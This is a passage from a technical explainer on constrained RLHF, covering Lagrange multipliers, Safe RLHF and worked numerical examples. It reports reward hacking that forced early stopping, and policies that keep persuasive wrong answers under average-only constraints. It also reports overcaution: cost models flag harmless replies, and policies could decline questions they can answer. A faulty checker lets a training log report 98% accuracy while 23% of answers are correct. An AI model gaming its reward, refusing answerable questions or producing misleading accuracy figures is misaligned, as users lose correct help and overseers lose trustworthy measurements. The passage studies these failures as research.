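Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it. For any fixed λ, the policy maximises a weighted sum in which correctness is worth λ points. After each round, the multiplier changes according to how far accuracy is from the target:

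$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - \text{measured accuracy})\big)$$

where η is the step size. Suppose the target is 80% in the four-answer example, with β = 1, η = 5 and λ starting at zero. One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer's style, and a fact-checker marks it right or wrong.
3. The algorithm adds λ points to each correct answer's score and updates the policy.
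4. The program measures the share of correct answers and updates λ.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each policy update reaches the best policy for the current λ. In the first round, λ is 0, so correctness adds nothing to the reward, and 55% of answers are correct. That is about 25 points short of the target, so λ rises to 1.23. In the next round, accuracy is 81%, slightly over the target, so λ falls to 1.18. It soon settles at about 1.17, where exactly 80% of answers are correct.

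This number measures how quickly the best achievable value of style reward minus KL penalty falls as the required accuracy rises. Raising the requirement from 80% to 81% would lower that value by about 0.012 points.

With a Lagrange multiplier, λ, the developer does not have to guess a fixed weight. If the policy starts giving answers that are more stylish but wrong, accuracy drops and λ rises until the policy meets the accuracy target again. The developer sets this target, unlike with the automatic weights of He and colleagues.

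In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) find the multiplier λ without training the policy. They prove that the average harmfulness of the best policy's answers never rises as λ increases. A binary search on a small set of prompts can therefore find the right λ, which the system can then use to pick the best of several sampled answers.

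### The minimum holds only on average

Unlike a gate, which applies to each answer's reward, the constraint applies to the policy's average accuracy. If half of the prompts ask about general knowledge and half about medicine, a policy that is right on 98% of the general knowledge questions and 62% of the medical ones meets the 80% target.

The remaining errors also tend to be persuasive. The multiplier λ is the same for every prompt, so under strong optimisation a λ of 1.17 corrects only the questions where the most stylish false answer beats the best true one on style by less than 1.17 points. The policy still gives the false answer when the lead is larger. A developer can set a separate minimum for medical questions, with its own multiplier, but that minimum still applies only to the average across those questions.

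Theoretical guarantees have the same limitation. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) proves bounds on how far a learned policy can fall short of a required average, but states that these bounds don't cover individual prompts or answers, or a shift to different prompts after training.

### The first versions for language models

Two papers from October 2023 brought this approach to language models. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop training from pushing a reward too high. They trained GPT-2, a small and already old model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The true objective was an average of other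 measures of the text's quality and diversity.

As training raised either reward alone, the true objective improved and then got worse. The value of the reward at which the decline began is called its "proxy point". Because the two rewards were correlated, the best values for them together differed from the proxy points found separately. The most successful method held both rewards at these joint values and otherwise kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model. In this method, the multiplier on each reward can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down when it overshoots.

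This method beat PPO with fixed weights when the team tuned both with the same number of preliminary runs. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse, so the developer has to locate the proxy points fairly precisely. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that locating them requires some access to the true objective. They also developed a version that searches for the points during a single run, but it needs the same access.

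Dai, Chen and colleagues later tested a version of this method as a baseline. It kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold score continued to change. Quality can change while the average reward stays the same because many different policies can earn that reward, and some of them give worse answers than others.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) put a limit on harmfulness. Workers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked an answer safe only if it avoided all 14 categories of harm. Separating the two questions raised agreement between workers from about 62% to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety. One model learned a helpfulness reward and another learned a harm cost.

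A limit on an ordinary Bradley–Terry score has no definite meaning because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Dai, Pan and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores.

"Safe RLHF" first requires every answer to have a cost of zero or less, then relaxes this to a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the limit for every answer. An average lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average exactly zero. Later training rounds required an average of −3 or lower, which leaves less room for harmful answers to be offset.

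Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round used new data, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

Comparing the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of the constraint. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the multiplier did. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value leads to the same best policy, so some of the multiplier's advantage could come from reaching a value between 2 and 5, a range the team didn't test with fixed weights.

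Even with the constraint, the researchers had to stop training early, because they found that training for too long against the same reward and cost models easily led to reward hacking. They compared versions from different points in each run and picked one that had trained enough but not too much, partly by having people evaluate a small set of answers.

### Multipliers that don't settle

In the example with β = 1, the multiplier settled within a few rounds, but it never settles with β = 0.1 and the same step size.

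| Round | Multiplier | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 4.00 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 3.00 | almost 100% |
| 4 | 2.00 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 6 | 0.72 | 27% |
| 7 | 3.37 | almost 100% |

The right multiplier λ here is about 0.96. Under this much pressure, a small change in λ changes accuracy a lot, so each correction overshoots. With a step size of 1, λ would settle, but a developer can't easily work out a safe step size for a real model in advance.

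Optimisation can also fail to converge when the steps are small. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simple game in which one player adjusts x to raise the product xy and the other adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players move at once with step size α, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, so they spiral outwards. At α = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in 100 steps.

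The multiplier λ and accuracy can oscillate in a similar way. λ keeps rising while accuracy is below the target, so by the time accuracy reaches the target, λ is too high and accuracy overshoots. λ then falls for too long, accuracy drops below the target, and the cycle repeats.

Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all rounds approaches the solution, which is little help to a developer who releases the model from the final round. If accuracy swings between 70% and 90%, the average can be 80% while the released model scores 70%.

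Developers use several remedies. Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multipliers within a fixed range, and Dai, Pan and colleagues based their updates on a moving average of the cost. A moving average also reduces measurement noise. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 answers has a standard error of four percentage points, which is enough to move λ by 0.2 at a step size of 5.

Li, Ju and Shroff propose basing each update on a prediction of the other side's next update. They prove that the final policy then converges to the solution if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints by a margin. The full proof applies to a policy that can assign any probabilities. For a neural network, they prove only that the policy ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on how well the network can represent the best policy and how accurately training estimates the updates.

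Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid the adjustable multiplier altogether. They use a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy violates the constraint. For accuracy, the objective would be

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max(0,\; \tau - \mathbb{E}[a])$$

An ordinary weighted sum keeps rewarding accuracy beyond the target, but this penalty has no effect once the target is met. When the penalty is added to the four-answer example at β = 1, any weight λ above 1.17 gives 80% correct answers, so λ has to be large enough but doesn't need precise tuning.

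The researchers prove a limit on the violation. Missing the target by some amount costs λ times that amount, so it pays only if it brings at least that much extra reward. If style rewards run from 0 to 2, a λ of 200 keeps the shortfall within one percentage point. (Their theorem uses the largest absolute reward. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, the gap between the best and worst can be twice that, and λ has to be twice as large.)

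In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without checking it against this condition, and they add a KL penalty that the theorem leaves out. The theorem therefore does not fully justify the word "certifiable" for their trained models. They also acknowledge that the constraint is still an average. People preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

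### From harmlessness to accuracy

None of these experiments constrained factual accuracy. Moskovitz and colleagues measured overlap with reference replies and other features of the text. The studies by Dai, Pan and colleagues, by Pandit and colleagues, and by Chittepu and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness. The Safe RLHF study covered accuracy only indirectly. One of its 14 kinds of harm was misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. People and GPT-4 both judged helpfulness, and GPT-4's instructions listed accurate information as one of nine factors.

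Success with harmlessness constraints may not carry over to accuracy, because a model can nearly always avoid harm by refusing but can't be right about facts it never learned. Suppose a model can answer at most 70% of a set of obscure questions correctly, and the developer requires 80%. The model is always at least 10 percentage points short, so at a step size of 5 the multiplier on the accuracy constraint rises by at least 0.5 every round, and the style reward eventually has almost no influence.

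The developer can make the target reachable by counting "I don't know" as acceptable. But then the policy can also meet the target by declining questions it could have answered, unless the main reward favours a useful answer strongly enough. Capping the multiplier instead would stop it from growing forever but leave the target unmet.

### When the constrained score is itself wrong

A constraint guarantees something only about the score it uses. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model's scores depended more on alarming words than on meaning. When a user wanted a realistic lock-picking scene for a book and the reply advised calling a locksmith, the cost model rated this harmless reply as unsafe. It also rated a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal used the words "dangerous and unethical".

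Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training data. Five answers to a prompt provide five safe-or-unsafe labels but ten comparisons. If all five are safe, the comparisons still push up the cost of the least safe one, and this can outweigh its label. They therefore trained their own cost model on labels alone, and it agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time.

False alarms like these make a policy overcautious. A checker that accepts false answers is a greater danger to accuracy. Suppose the checker in the four-answer example accepts the showy, wrong answer, and the developer requires that the checker accept 80% of answers.

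| | Answers the checker accepts | Multiplier | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/β = 1 | 80% | 0.26 | 59% |
| 1/β = 3 | 98% | 0 | 23% |

At 1/β = 3, the style reward alone brings the accepted share above the target, so the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint has no effect. The policy is the same as one trained on the style reward without an accuracy constraint, but the training log shows 98% accuracy.

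A developer who needs a score of 80% can allow for random error by requiring 84% on a measurement that may be four points too high. But Latham and Moharrami point out that if the model behind the score can't represent the true quality, some error may remain however many comparisons it learns from. Finding such an error requires checking a sample of the trained policy's accepted answers against a better source, such as a paediatrician's knowledge of what pasteurisation does to the spores in honey.
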